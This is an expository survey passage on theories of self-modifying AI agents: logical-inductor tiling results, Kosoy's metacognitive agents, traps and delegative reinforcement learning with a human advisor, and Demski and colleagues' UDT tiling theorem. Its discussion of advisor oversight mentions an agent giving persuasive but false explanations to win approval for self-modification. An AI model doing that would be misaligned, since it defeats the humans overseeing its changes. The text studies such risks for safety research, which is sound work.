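A parent has to trust a successor's choices as well as its beliefs. In 2018 Alex Appel published a theorem about an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose its actions, credited the proof to a colleague, and explained what stood in the way of a general result. The agent picks 0 or 1 every day, and a computable utility function scores the whole infinite sequence of actions. Each day the inductor estimates the utility of taking each action and then carrying on as usual, and the agent takes the action with the higher estimate. The theorem rescales utility as time passes, because otherwise the effect of each later action would shrink towards zero.

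Let B be any fast program that writes out a list of actions without looking at the world. For any fixed number of steps *c*, the agent eventually expects to do at least as well by choosing for itself as by letting B choose for the next *c* steps. For a single step, this follows from the agent's rule for choosing. For two steps, the agent expects that tomorrow it will rate its own choice at least as high as B's. A logical inductor's estimate today matches what it expects to estimate tomorrow, so the agent rates its own choice at least as high today. Repeating this argument extends the result to *c* steps.

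The theorem covers only programs that the agent can predict, so it leaves out the ones that Vingean reflection is about. At one step, the proof replaces "whatever B does" with the particular action that B takes, and the inductor can do this only if it can work out that action in advance. It can't do that if B responds to the world or to the inductor's future prices, or if B is as powerful as the agent.

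The theorem also assumes that the agent values "I will act" as highly as the particular action it takes. An environment violates this assumption if it predicts the agent and rewards only the action the agent does not take. The agent comes to value each action at one half, since it takes each about half the time, but it values "I will act" at zero. The assumption must also hold after any *c* steps of past choices, including choices the agent didn't make. With two actions and *c* = 10, there are 1,024 possible sequences of past choices, and the agent has made only one of them.

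The proof also fails if *c* grows with time, because each extra step adds conditions that the inductor has to learn. If the condition for step *t* takes 2ᵗ days to learn and each day adds another condition, the inductor will always have some left to learn. An agent like this might know that a thousand days of steady work would be worthwhile and still not begin, because it doubts that it would keep working every day.

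Even the limited theorem requires a modified inductor. Ordinary traders bet on sentences from all of mathematics, and nothing directs them to the ones about the agent's own situation. The theorem therefore assumes an inductor in which every trader has a record of the agent's past actions.

A follow-up post, *probabilistic tiling preliminary attempt*, avoids long chains by looking one step ahead. Each day the agent chooses an action together with the program that will choose for it the next day. The post derives tiling for an agent that maximises expected utility from four assumptions:

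- The agent values "I will act" as highly as the action it actually takes.
- The environment is fair, so learning that the agent itself chose an action is not bad news about what the action leads to.
- By the next day, the agent can compute what a rival program would do.
- The agent trusts its next-day estimates, given facts that it will know for certain by then.

The assumption about rival programs lets the agent copy a good move without changing how it decides. Suppose the world rewards a dance that the agent only half remembers but another program can perform perfectly. If the agent can compute the other program's next step, it can dance that step itself. If it can't, it has a reason to turn into the other program.

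This is an improvement because the agent doesn't have to predict the rival today, but it must still be powerful enough to compute every rival's move when the time comes. The proof also uses exact equalities, which a logical inductor reaches only in the limit, and it fails if the agent sometimes explores by acting at random. Without exploration, however, the agent's estimates for actions it rarely takes become unreliable. A commenter objected that the trust assumption fails for a true but undecidable sentence, since an inductor never becomes certain of it. The assumption was meant to cover only facts that are settled by the next day, but the post's author later became less confident of it in general.

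The tiling theorem that Demski and colleagues sketched in 2025 assumes logical omniscience, the ability to see every consequence of one's beliefs at once. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to replace this assumption with a single condition on an inductor. Another of the theorem's assumptions then holds only up to an error whose average over time goes to zero. Large errors can still recur forever, as long as they become rare.

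### Kosoy's four complaints

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy allows that logical induction may be useful but gives four reasons why it is not enough. One is that it concerns what an agent believes rather than what it achieves. An agent with accurate probabilities for millions of sentences can still choose badly if none of them is relevant to its choice. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm doesn't make decisions or choose what to think about. Bounded inductive rationality, a later theory, applies a test similar to logical induction's to an agent's choices.

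Another complaint is that the guarantees have no useful rates. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in general there can't be any. Suppose a program could name, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. The price of a sentence that is not a theorem approaches some limit below $1. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while also checking whether, for some margin, its price was still too low after the named day. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would give a program that decides which sentences are theorems, and no such program exists.

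This result covers all sentences at once, so it does not rule out good rates for a narrower class, such as claims about programs that finish within a known time. But Kosoy also objects that the inductor learns from theorems in a fixed order. If an agent's decision depends on the output of one program, the agent should run that program, whereas a logical inductor has to wait until the deductive process reaches a theorem about the output.

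Kosoy's complaint about the amount of computation is easier to answer in principle. The inductor has to keep every polynomial-time trader from exploiting it, and it searches for its prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one could admit only faster traders, such as those that run in time proportional to *n*². The resulting inductor would need less computation but recognise fewer patterns, though it would still be impractical.

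Finally, the inductor doesn't use what it learns to improve its own learning. Successful traders gain influence over the prices as they grow richer, but the algorithm keeps adding traders from the same list in the same order, even if it has learned which kinds of trader tend to do well.

### An agent that runs programs

Kosoy's alternative is the metacognitive agent, which she first called Turing reinforcement learning. This agent acts on the world and observes it, and also has an inner channel through which it can run any program and see the output. It learns about programs by trying things, just as it learns about the world, and decides which programs are worth running.

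Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both what programs output and what the world is like. Suppose a prize lies behind the left door if a certain distant digit of π is even, and behind the right door if it is odd. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the digit being even and the prize being on the left, and 1/2 to the digit being odd and the prize being on the right. If the prize is worth 1 and running a program to compute the digit reduces the payoff by 0.1, the agent expects 0.5 from guessing and 0.9 from running the program first.

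Kosoy suggests going further and putting all the agent's beliefs about the world "inside quotation". The agent holds a program that generates possible worlds, and its hypotheses are about what this program and others output. It can then consider the hypothesis "the world behaves like program *q*" even if *q* would take a century to run, because the hypothesis is one short sentence. If the world is computable, the truth about it is among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent is uncertain only about computations. Non-realizability remains for computations, because no computable hypothesis gives the output of every program. The agent therefore still needs incomplete models, such as "this program never outputs a number above 100".

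Infra-Bayesian physicalism, another of Kosoy's theories, also includes programs in the agent's hypotheses, which describe the state of the physical world, the programs running in it and their outputs. The agent looks for itself among those programs instead of describing the world from its own point of view, so, unlike AIXI, it can count a short physical law as simple. Its goals can also refer to programs that it never observes, whereas AIXI's goals depend only on its observations. Kosoy knows of no way to get the same result from the other approaches to non-realizability.

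### Regret bounds for an agent that can compute

A metacognitive regret bound extends infra-Bayesian regret to models of both the world and the outputs of programs, and to policies that also choose which programs to run.

Kosoy compares this with two ordinary kinds of bound. One leaves out programs and depends only on what the model implies about the outside world. The other assumes that the agent already knows the output of every program. Suppose the prize game repeats every day with a new digit of π, and Murphy can't see the agent's coin tosses. The table gives the best daily reward under each bound, which the agent must approach to satisfy it.

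| Standard | Digit costs 0.1 to compute | Digit takes too long to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore programs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Metacognitive | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Know every output already | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An agent that always tosses a coin has no regret by the standard that ignores programs, although it could earn almost twice as much by computing the digits. No real agent can meet the omniscient standard when the digits take too long to compute. The metacognitive standard is the most the agent can secure by computing. Kosoy therefore thinks that metacognitive regret bounds are stronger than ordinary infra-Bayesian ones and still feasible, while requiring low regret by the omniscient standard leads back to uncomputable agents like AIXI.

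Kosoy's claim that metacognitive bounds are stronger applies to the usual classes of infra-Bayesian models. In principle, the general theory, which allows models to include fixed amounts of reward, can express a metacognitive bound as an ordinary one. But she expects this to require models so peculiar that nobody would think of them without starting from metacognitive agents.

The case for feasibility is much less complete. It lacks a theorem that gives a rich class of hypotheses about programs and a fast algorithm with low regret on all of them. One starting point is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. For example, an automaton with three states can read a string and report whether the number of 1s is divisible by three. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton if they can run it on inputs of their choice and ask for a counterexample whenever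 their guess is wrong. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states.

An agent can run a program, but it has to find counterexamples itself. It can do this by predicting outputs from its current guess, since every wrong prediction is a counterexample, and this limits the total number of mistakes. The number of states is a bigger obstacle. A program that tracks 40 independent yes-or-no facts can need 2⁴⁰ states, or about a trillion. Kosoy hopes for algorithms whose resource needs grow with the length of a compact description of the automaton rather than the number of states, but she presents this as a research direction.

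### Learning to learn, and what it is safe to run

Kosoy has also proposed a definition that answers her complaint about logical induction's fixed way of learning. For any program that outputs beliefs about other programs, the agent's class of hypotheses should include "the beliefs that this program outputs are true", with little added complexity. If the hypothesis is true, an agent with a good enough regret bound has to learn it and then use those beliefs as the starting point for further learning. The hypothesis can refer to itself, because the beliefs can be about the program's own output, but a fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has a consistent interpretation. The proposal includes no example of an agent that satisfies the definition.

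Such an agent would benefit from studying programs indefinitely only if there were always more to find. Kosoy has tried to capture this in a conjecture that every true hypothesis of a suitable kind has a true refinement that the agent could never reach by adding a finite number of observations to what it already had. She thinks this very probable but has not proved it. It wouldn't be enough for every true hypothesis to leave some fact out, because an agent could just memorise that fact. It also wouldn't be enough for a better hypothesis to settle infinitely many further questions, because an agent that knows some easy rules of computation and memorises "2 + 2 = 4" can then predict infinitely many programs that begin by checking this sum.

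The inner channel might also help with traps. Even where optimal planning is intractable, an agent can often compute what its prior predicts after a given history. Kosoy's sketch treats each such prediction as a program to run. By running many of these programs, the agent can learn a coarser model, such as a rule for which actions are safe, and plan with it. This reduces the computing problem but doesn't supply missing evidence, so in the two-button worlds the agent still can't work out which button is the good one.

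The sketch assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm. Kosoy considers this a reasonable approximation, and it clearly is for a program that computes digits of π. The assumption is weakest for a capable successor, because an agent that runs one as a test may already have let it act on the world.

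## Self-modification as an irreversible action

An agent can't compare two successors by becoming one and then the other, as a gambler might try two slot machines, because the first successor may never give back control. Kosoy therefore treats a bad self-modification as a trap, like jumping off a cliff, and looks for a regret bound that holds even when the environment contains traps.

### A theorem that the agent never has to prove

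Unlike the valve agents, a learner proves nothing before it acts. It updates its beliefs and takes the action given by a fixed rule. The designer proves the regret bound beforehand, in any theory that mathematicians accept. The algorithm never has to represent the theorem, so it never needs the step that Löb's theorem blocked.

The designer's theorem still has to cover what happens after the agent rewrites itself. In 2018 Kosoy proposed treating the rewritten agent as part of the environment. Any event that destroys the agent or changes its program becomes a transition to a state that the agent can never leave, whose reward is the value of the world continuing without the original agent. Suppose a plant controller gets a reward of 0.6 a round and can install an upgrade. If the upgrade shares the controller's goals and runs the plant better, the reward in the final state might be 0.9 a round.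 If the upgrade is flawed, it might be 0.1. The same approach covers an intruder who changes the agent's software, so it also partly removes AIXI's fixed boundary between agent and world.

The device replaces everything the successor will think or do with a stream of rewards, so the designer needs no theorem about the successor's reasoning. However, it does not explain how the agent could learn whether the reward is 0.9 or 0.1. If the agent learns this by installing the upgrade, it can no longer use the information, because the installation is irreversible.

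If the successor is another learner with a fixed rule, a regret bound for it is an ordinary theorem, which the first agent could prove without assuming that its own theory is sound. The Löbian obstacle arises again only if the successor chooses its actions by searching for proofs in the first agent's theory. But the regret bound holds only in the environments that the theorem assumes, and most such theorems assume that there are no traps.

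### Heaven, hell and the usual assumptions

In Kosoy's version of the two-button worlds, one button leads to heaven, the other leads to hell, and an agent that presses neither button within a minute goes to hell. As before, every policy has a regret of at least one half in at least one of the two worlds, so the best the agent can do is toss a coin.

Now suppose the two buttons are upgrades, and the agent can refuse both and keep earning 0.6. Always refusing gives a regret of 0.4 in both worlds, and every other policy has regret above 0.4 in at least one. Refusing therefore minimizes the worst-case regret, but that regret does not vanish as the agent becomes more patient, so no algorithm learns this pair of worlds.

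*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ways around this. One is to assume that the environment has no traps. The other is to divide time into episodes, and either reset the world after each episode or compare the agent only with the best it could have done from the start of the current episode. With that comparison, an agent that falls into a trap at the start of the third of 1,000 episodes has a regret of at most one episode's reward. It has lost 998 episodes, but its regret is zero from the fourth onwards because no action could improve its reward by then.

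Algorithms with good bounds of this kind on broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they come across, because they keep trying actions at random. Neither convention suits a spaceship, a surgical robot or an agent that can modify itself, unless the system can train in a simulation that includes everything important.

Jessica Taylor, who had worked with Leike and Fallenstein on reflective oracles, questioned the notion of a trap in comments on Kosoy's 2018 agenda. She pointed out that if a trap is a set of states an agent can't leave, the second law of thermodynamics implies that the universe is full of traps, because nothing returns from high entropy to low. Kosoy answered that a trap is an action that loses long-term value in expectation. If the universe will run down whatever the agent does, that decline doesn't make any action a trap, because no action does worse than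 the best one available.

Her paper makes this precise for ordinary Markov decision processes with a finite number of states, which leave Murphy nothing to choose. Let Q⁰(s, a) be the best value that remains after taking action *a* in state *s*, in the limit as γ approaches 1. The safe actions are those that keep this value as high as possible:

$$\mathcal{A}^0(s) = \arg\max_a Q^0(s,a)$$

Installing the flawed upgrade is a trap, since it lowers the long-run value from at least 0.6 to 0.1. Delaying a good upgrade is not a trap as long as the agent can still install it later, because a finite delay does not lower the value in the limit. For an agent with a fixed amount of patience, the distinction is less sharp, and Kosoy would call an action a trap if it loses a substantial fraction of the value.

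### Asking an advisor

No algorithm can avoid unknown traps without some prior knowledge. People usually have this knowledge for tasks they can do, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. Delegative reinforcement learning lets the agent obtain it from an advisor, such as a human operator. In each round, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the advisor and observes both the advisor's action and the result.

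The agent starts with N hypotheses. Each one specifies how the world responds to actions and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. Kosoy assumes that the advisor is "ε-sane", which means that in every state

- the advisor never takes an action outside 𝒜⁰(s), and so never enters a trap;
- the advisor takes some optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

The two conditions allow a very poor advisor. Where nothing is dangerous, as with slot machines, an advisor who pulls arms at random satisfies both for a small enough ε. So the agent can't get a good result just by delegating every time.

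Suppose the agent runs a machine with a slow and a fast setting. In world 1 the fast setting is safe and more productive, and the operator uses it in 5% of rounds. In world 2 the fast setting wrecks the machine, and the operator never uses it. The agent gives each world a probability of one half. At the start of each stretch of rounds it picks a world by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy for that world. If it draws world 2, it runs the machine slowly without delegating, since the operator does this in both worlds. If it draws world 1, the best policy is to use the fast setting, but the agent delegates to the operator because world 2 is still possible and the operator would never use that setting there.

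If the operator then chooses the fast setting, the agent learns that world 2 is false and uses the fast setting from then on without asking. Each time the operator chooses the slow setting, the odds in favour of world 1 fall by 5%. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 1%, it drops world 1 after the operator has chosen the slow setting 90 times in a row. If world 1 is true, the agent delegates about 20 times on average, and there is a 1% chance (0.95^90 ≈ 0.01) that the operator chooses the slow setting all 90 times and the agent keeps the machine slow for ever. If world 2 is true, the agent never wrecks the machine.

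The threshold, which the paper calls η, allows the agent to take calculated risks. Without it, the agent would keep delegating as long as any hypothesis, however unlikely, implied that the advisor would avoid the action. A higher threshold reduces delegation but makes the agent more likely to drop the true hypothesis. The probability of dropping it is at most about ηN. Each delegation yields, on average, information at least proportional to ηε, and the agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε).

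Kosoy lets η shrink as the agent becomes more patient and obtains the following bound. For every one of the N hypotheses, if it is true and γ is close enough to 1,

$$R_\gamma < C\left(N^6 \,\ln N\,\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}+A\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

Here C is a constant, A is the number of actions, and *t̄* measures how much value the agent can lose from a recoverable mistake, averaged over the hypotheses. The regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1, even though the environments contain traps. If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its regret becomes ten times smaller and the bound on the number of delegations ten times larger. The advisor therefore acts in a smaller and smaller share of the rounds.

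The bound is weak when there are many hypotheses. Multiplying their number by 100 multiplies the bound by about 1,000, and the agent would have to look about a trillion times further ahead to bring it back down. This is partly due to the method of proof. The original theorem bounds the average regret over the hypotheses, and turning this into a guarantee for each one multiplies the bound by N, the number of hypotheses. Kosoy expected other kinds of bound to be possible, for instance in terms of the numbers of states and actions.

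Other conditions are harder to relax. The agent must see the full state of the world, and because its settings depend on γ, it must know in advance how far ahead it is planning. Its hypotheses must also include the true world, with a correct description of how the advisor behaves there. The theorem therefore handles traps but not non-realizability, while the infra-Bayesian bounds mostly do the opposite.

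The advisor must also be ready to act in any round, which is unrealistic if the agent makes many decisions a second. Treating a stretch of time as one action would avoid this, but Kosoy notes that it would make the regret bound exponentially worse. The theorem also assumes that an action has the same effects whoever takes it, but a human advisor will at least remember having acted. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that other agents' memories make traps a particularly acute problem, since an event that somebody remembers isn't fully reversible.

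The most important limit for self-modification is that the agent itself takes only actions it believes the advisor might take. If the advisor is an operator who would never install an upgrade without understanding it, the agent avoids flawed upgrades that nobody understands, but it also misses excellent ones that nobody understands. The bound weakens gradually as the operator becomes less likely to choose the best upgrade. When ε is small, making it a thousand times smaller multiplies the bound on regret by about 6 and the bound on delegations by about 180. If the operator would never choose the best upgrade, the second condition on the advisor fails and the theorem gives no guarantee.

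### The 2018 sketch

The regret bound for delegative reinforcement learning is a theorem about finite Markov decision processes, so it applies to self-modification only if the possible upgrades and their consequences fit into such a process. Kosoy's proposals about self-modification itself take up a few paragraphs of her 2018 agenda, and she proved nothing about them. She did not consider the subject a high priority. She wrote that the idea of a machine becoming extremely capable by repeatedly improving itself had little rigorous support, and that it was far from clear that the first machine with general intelligence would work that way. She thought the subject deserved some attention because of what it might mean for the growth of capabilities and because it might help with decision theory.

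Kosoy's first proposal applies delegation directly. Initially, the agent would only suggest modifications to itself and leave the decision to the advisor. The advisor would approve a modification only if the agent explained in ordinary language why it was safe and worth making. To keep the agent from giving a persuasive but false explanation, Kosoy wanted it to use only explanations that the advisor might have written without help.

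A condition like this rules out manipulation only to the extent that the advisor's own explanations are honest and correct. The problem of Vingean reflection also returns, because the more a proposed successor surpasses the advisor, the less likely it is that the advisor could have written a correct explanation of its safety. Kosoy's sketch relies on a person to establish that a successor is safe, using understandable reasons that the agent supplies, whereas the logicians wanted the agent to establish this itself.

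The second proposal treats self-modification as a game whose players are all the possible versions of the agent. The state of the game includes which version is running. Only that version moves, and one of its moves is to hand control to another version. Game theorists call this a stochastic game with a switching controller. A guarantee for learners in such games, for example with incomplete models, would also be a guarantee about self-modification. Kosoy suggested that one might treat the game as perfectly cooperative, because any modification that changes the agent's goals can count as a trap.

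Shared goals alone don't make such a game easy. Suppose version 1 can run the plant at 0.6 or hand control to version 2, which could run it at 0.9 but would run it at 0.2. Version 1 is right to keep control. Since version 2 never gets control, its bad plan has no effect, and neither version can improve the outcome by changing only its own plan. The problem disappears if every version plans well even for situations it doesn't expect to be in. If all versions also share the same beliefs and goals, the game reduces to one agent's planning problem. But that assumes later versions are competent and keep the goals, which is much of what a tiling theorem is supposed to show.

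Kosoy's remaining idea is that self-improvement could make the agent's algorithm run faster on the particular computer it uses. It could not add much in theory, because the agent's first algorithm would already run in polynomial time and have a regret bound close to the best possible. Each gain in speed would make the search for the next one faster, up to the limit set by the best possible implementation. Kosoy left open whether the improvement could be exponentially fast for a while before it reached that limit.

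### Taylor's objections

Taylor questioned the assumption that the advisor avoids catastrophic actions and sometimes takes the best one. To tell which actions are catastrophic, the advisor would have to understand much of the agent's reasoning, including its model of the world. Kosoy agreed that an advisor who acts sensibly alone may not do so when working with the agent. People act on thoughts that don't show in their past behaviour, and an advisor who takes over in the middle of the agent's plan doesn't know the reasoning behind it. She proposed that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. Because the agent imitates what a sane advisor might do, it would have to continue the diary, and anyone who took over could read it.

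Taylor replied that this didn't cover an agent that changes the world in ways the advisor doesn't understand. If the agent is carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, an advisor who knows nothing about reactors won't act sensibly. The agent could write the plan in the diary first, but she thought this amounted to requiring the agent to be transparent. Kosoy agreed, and said the advantage was that nobody would have to add transparency by a separate technique. The advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of it, so the agent wouldn't either. She acknowledged that the idea still needed a formal analysis.

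Taylor raised another objection, about predictions of the distant future. Kosoy had described an agent that can't tell whether it is on Earth or in a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence, which tries to make the agent do harm on Earth. When the two hypotheses call for different actions, the agent delegates to its advisor, sees the advisor behave as people on Earth would, and drops the simulation hypothesis. Taylor thought this gave up on letting the agent make long-term predictions. If two advisors disagree about tomorrow, one can wait and see who is right, but there is no easy test of a prediction about the next century. Kosoy answered that she was not giving up on long-term predictions in general. Traps make some questions impossible to settle by experiment, and for those the agent has to rely on what it learned from the advisor, which she accepted amounts to human judgment.

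Kosoy and Taylor's longest disagreement was about whether regret bounds are the right standard. An advisor can pass on knowledge about traps, but someone must first have acquired it. Kosoy's tentative explanation was that humanity lives in a fairly forgiving environment, where one person or a small group can hardly ruin everything. History would then resemble learning in episodes, with each human life as an episode. Taylor thought that people avoid traps by thinking as well as by learning, citing the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals and the avoidance of nuclear war. Nobody is born with the knowledge these required or could discover it alone in a lifetime, and nobody can test a theory of deterrence by starting wars.

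Kosoy replied that by learning she meant only that the agent doesn't know the true environment at the start, which allows for any amount of thinking. She also noted that governments acted on the ozone layer after some damage was already apparent, so people did not have to get it right the first time. She wanted to formalise an environment in which an agent can learn enough about each trap before reaching it. She imagined a series of increasingly powerful learners: evolution, then humanity, then individuals. Each would inherit what the previous one had learned and so could explore its own level safely.

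Taylor then considered an agent that gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time. If the agent regularly draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and acts on it, each draw has a 5% chance of starting a war. Kosoy expected a suitable agent to drop the hypothesis first, because the theory assumes that the agent's initial peaceful policy does reasonably well, and that policy would be losing value quickly if the hypothesis were true. This rules out the hypothesis by assumption, without any evidence against it. Delegation would also prevent the war, as long as the advisor would never start one.

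Taylor concluded that one should keep both button worlds and give up asymptotic optimality, which requires regret to vanish in every environment of the class. She argued that this requirement suits limited problems that an agent can attempt many times, but not decisions about the course of a civilisation. For such decisions she preferred an agent more like AIXI, with a fixed and well-chosen prior. Kosoy agreed that an agent could aim at Bayes-optimality instead, and that regret bounds would still be useful for showing that people's knowledge and values reach the machine. But she doubted that Bayes-optimality would explain intelligence, because an agent that does well only on average would succeed in the actual world by coincidence.

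Taylor didn't think this was a coincidence, since evolution tries out many simple priors and keeps those that work. She granted that Bayesian theory doesn't explain why a simple prior that works in our universe exists, and that this needs an explanation. She looked for one in specific features of the world, such as most effects staying local and dying away. Kosoy thought this amounted to saying that the world is effectively reversible for humanity as long as nobody applies too much optimising power to it. That condition is most likely to fail when a successor is much more capable than its makers.

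*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still listed traps as an open problem in 2023. One direction it proposes, called "expanding safety envelope", requires no advisor. The agent starts with a set of actions known to be safe, and exploring them may show that others are safe, which it can then explore in turn. Its performance is compared with that of the best policy that uses only actions it could discover to be safe, so it incurs no regret for forgoing an upgrade that it could never show to be safe. With a rich set of hypotheses, however, the agent could at best establish safety approximately. Kosoy thought that guaranteeing any kind of optimality for an agent that sometimes takes risky actions would probably be intractable.

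## Conditions under which a self-modifying agent keeps its goals and its ability to learn

Kosoy's work on traps concerns how much an agent loses by changing itself badly. Demski and colleagues ask whether an agent that could change itself would want to. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, even if it could. The two can be the same agent at different times, and a way of deciding tiles if earlier versions of the agent trust later ones. Trust depends on which modifications are possible, since an agent would leave almost any successor unmodified if the only alternative were to break it.

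The tiling theorem requires the agent to have particular beliefs about how it makes choices, and most of the theorem's assumptions concern those beliefs. Like a regret bound, the theorem doesn't require the agent to prove anything.

### Two rules for choosing

Let π\* be the agent's policy, *u* its utility and *p* its prior, meaning its beliefs before it observes anything. Demski and colleagues study two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent responds to each observation as it would have wanted to commit itself to responding beforehand. UDT 1.0 chooses the response to each observation *o* separately:

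$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_p\left[u \mid \pi^*(o)=a\right]$$

UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses one:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_p\left[u \mid \pi^*=\pi\right]$$

Inside the expectation, "π\*(o) = a" is a sentence in the agent's own language that means "I do *a*". The agent can therefore consider actions that it will not take.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can choose differently when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, hears that this is its second turn, and presses again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other press will be red with probability *q*, whatever it does now, then red is worth 5*q* dollars and green 10(1 − *q*). A UDT 1.0 agent presses red whenever *q* is above two thirds. A UDT 1.1 agent compares all four combinations of presses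 and chooses green both times.

To represent self-modification, Demski and colleagues include actions that determine what the agent will do at some other observation. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. They also assume that the world is fair, meaning that rewards depend on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. A penalty for walking east is fair because the agent could have walked west, but a penalty for running on one type of processor is unfair.

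In a fair world, a policy that rewrites itself has exactly the same value as one that behaves the same way without rewriting itself, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But this agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation. With only 40 possible observations and two actions for each, it has to compare 2⁴⁰ policies, or about a trillion. Its later self also has nothing left to work out, so the theorem is of little help in understanding trust in a successor whose choices one can't predict.

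A UDT 1.0 agent leaves choices to its later self, but it can still have good reason to rewrite itself. In the button game with *q* = 0.8, its best option is red, worth $4. If it could press green and rewrite itself to press green the second time, it would expect $10. Any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 must therefore exclude coordination failures like this one. Demski and colleagues first tried assuming that whenever some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own actions. They were dissatisfied with the resulting tiling theorem because the agent's trust in itself depends on what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

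### The tiling theorem

Their main theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision rule. Let *o* be today's observation and *ō* a later one. Today's self-modifying action aₘ has the harmless twin âₘ, and it forces the agent to do *ā* when it observes *ō*. There are five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: aₘ fixes the response to one other observation only, and *ā* is not itself a self-modification.
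- Fine-grained fairness: aₘ is worth exactly as much as âₘ would be if the agent were going to do *ā* at *ō* anyway.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will produce.
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the best action at *ō*, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair of actions for *o* and *ō*.
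- Faith in joint argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "at *ō* I do whatever belongs to the best pair" as from the best pair itself.

Under these assumptions, for every self-modifying action aₘ,

$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[u \mid \pi^*(o)=a_m\right] \;\le\; \max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_p\left[u \mid \pi^*(o)=a\right]$$

where the maximum covers the actions that do not modify the agent. To see why, let *b* stand for the description "whatever belongs to the best pair at *ō*" and *c* for "whatever UDT 1.0 chooses at *ō*". The proof is then a chain of comparisons, with today's action written first and the later one second:

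$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[u\mid a_m] &= \mathbb{E}[u\mid \hat a_m,\bar a] && \text{(fairness)}\\
&\le \max_{a,a'} \mathbb{E}[u\mid a,a'] && \text{(a maximum)}\\
&\le \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[u\mid a,b] && \text{(faith)}\\
&= \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[u\mid a,c] && \text{(coordination)}\\
&= \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[u\mid a] && \text{(knowledge)}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the best pair of settings is to run a pump slowly today and fast tomorrow, worth 0.9. Wiring in tomorrow's fast setting is then worth at most 0.9. By the last three lines, the agent expects at least 0.9 from running the pump slowly today and choosing tomorrow's setting tomorrow, so it gains nothing by wiring the setting in.

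Faith in joint argmax is the most important assumption. Suppose the pump has 1,000 settings for tomorrow, and the agent has studied one of them closely and values it at 0.9. It expects its quick estimates of the others to contain errors, so the setting with the highest estimate may rank first only because of a lucky error. The agent could then reasonably value "whichever setting I rate highest tomorrow" at only 0.8, and it would wire in the setting it knows. The assumption rules this out. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent need not predict its later action but must value it as accurately as if it could. An alternative version in their appendix uses a simpler form of faith, but it also assumes that learning one of the agent's own actions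 never changes which action is best elsewhere, a severe restriction on the world.

The limit on self-modification is also severe, though Demski and colleagues expect that others can loosen it considerably. They think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't learn how good a permanent change is if its consequences never end. Kosoy met a similar difficulty with traps.

The theorem shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to rewrite itself. The agent may still be indifferent, and the theorem doesn't determine whether it would then rewrite itself. The theorem also holds for any utility function, so its conclusion about keeping goals applies to a badly designed agent as much as to a well-designed one.

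Demski and colleagues would like to replace the ideal reasoner in the theorem with one that, like a logical inductor, has to work out the consequences of its beliefs. An updateless agent follows the policy its earliest beliefs recommend, but an inductor's earliest prices are nearly arbitrary, so there is little reason to follow them. The inductor's knowledge also changes as it thinks, even when it observes nothing, so a policy has to assign actions to whole states of belief. But on any day the inductor has priced only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all their prices is longer than any of them. The inductor therefore assigns no probability to being in its current state. An unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat extends the prices to such long sentences and turns the inductor's changes of mind into ordinary Bayesian updates. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this construction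 and a few further conditions would give a more realistic tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one.

### Estimates that experience can correct

An agent might also learn the value of its own later choices by leaving some of them open and observing the results. Bounded inductive rationality, which Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2023, describes agents whose estimates depend on such tests. Each day the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward for its choice, and then receives the actual reward. The agent competes with hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option each day and predict its reward.

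The theory requires that the agent not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. Also, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent may go on ignoring it only if it has tested it. On test days the agent follows the hypothesis's recommendation and adds the reward minus the promise to a running total, which must fall without limit to justify ignoring the hypothesis.

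Suppose a hypothesis promises 0.9 a day for a certain pump setting. If the setting really pays 0.7 on average, the record falls by 0.2 per test and reaches about −10 after 50 tests, so the agent can ignore the promise. If the setting pays 0.9 or a little more, the record doesn't fall, and the agent has to raise its estimate to about 0.9. Since it isn't allowed to overestimate, it must then earn about 0.9. Either demand would be trivial without the other, because an agent that always expects nothing never overestimates, and an agent that always expects the maximum never has to test anything.

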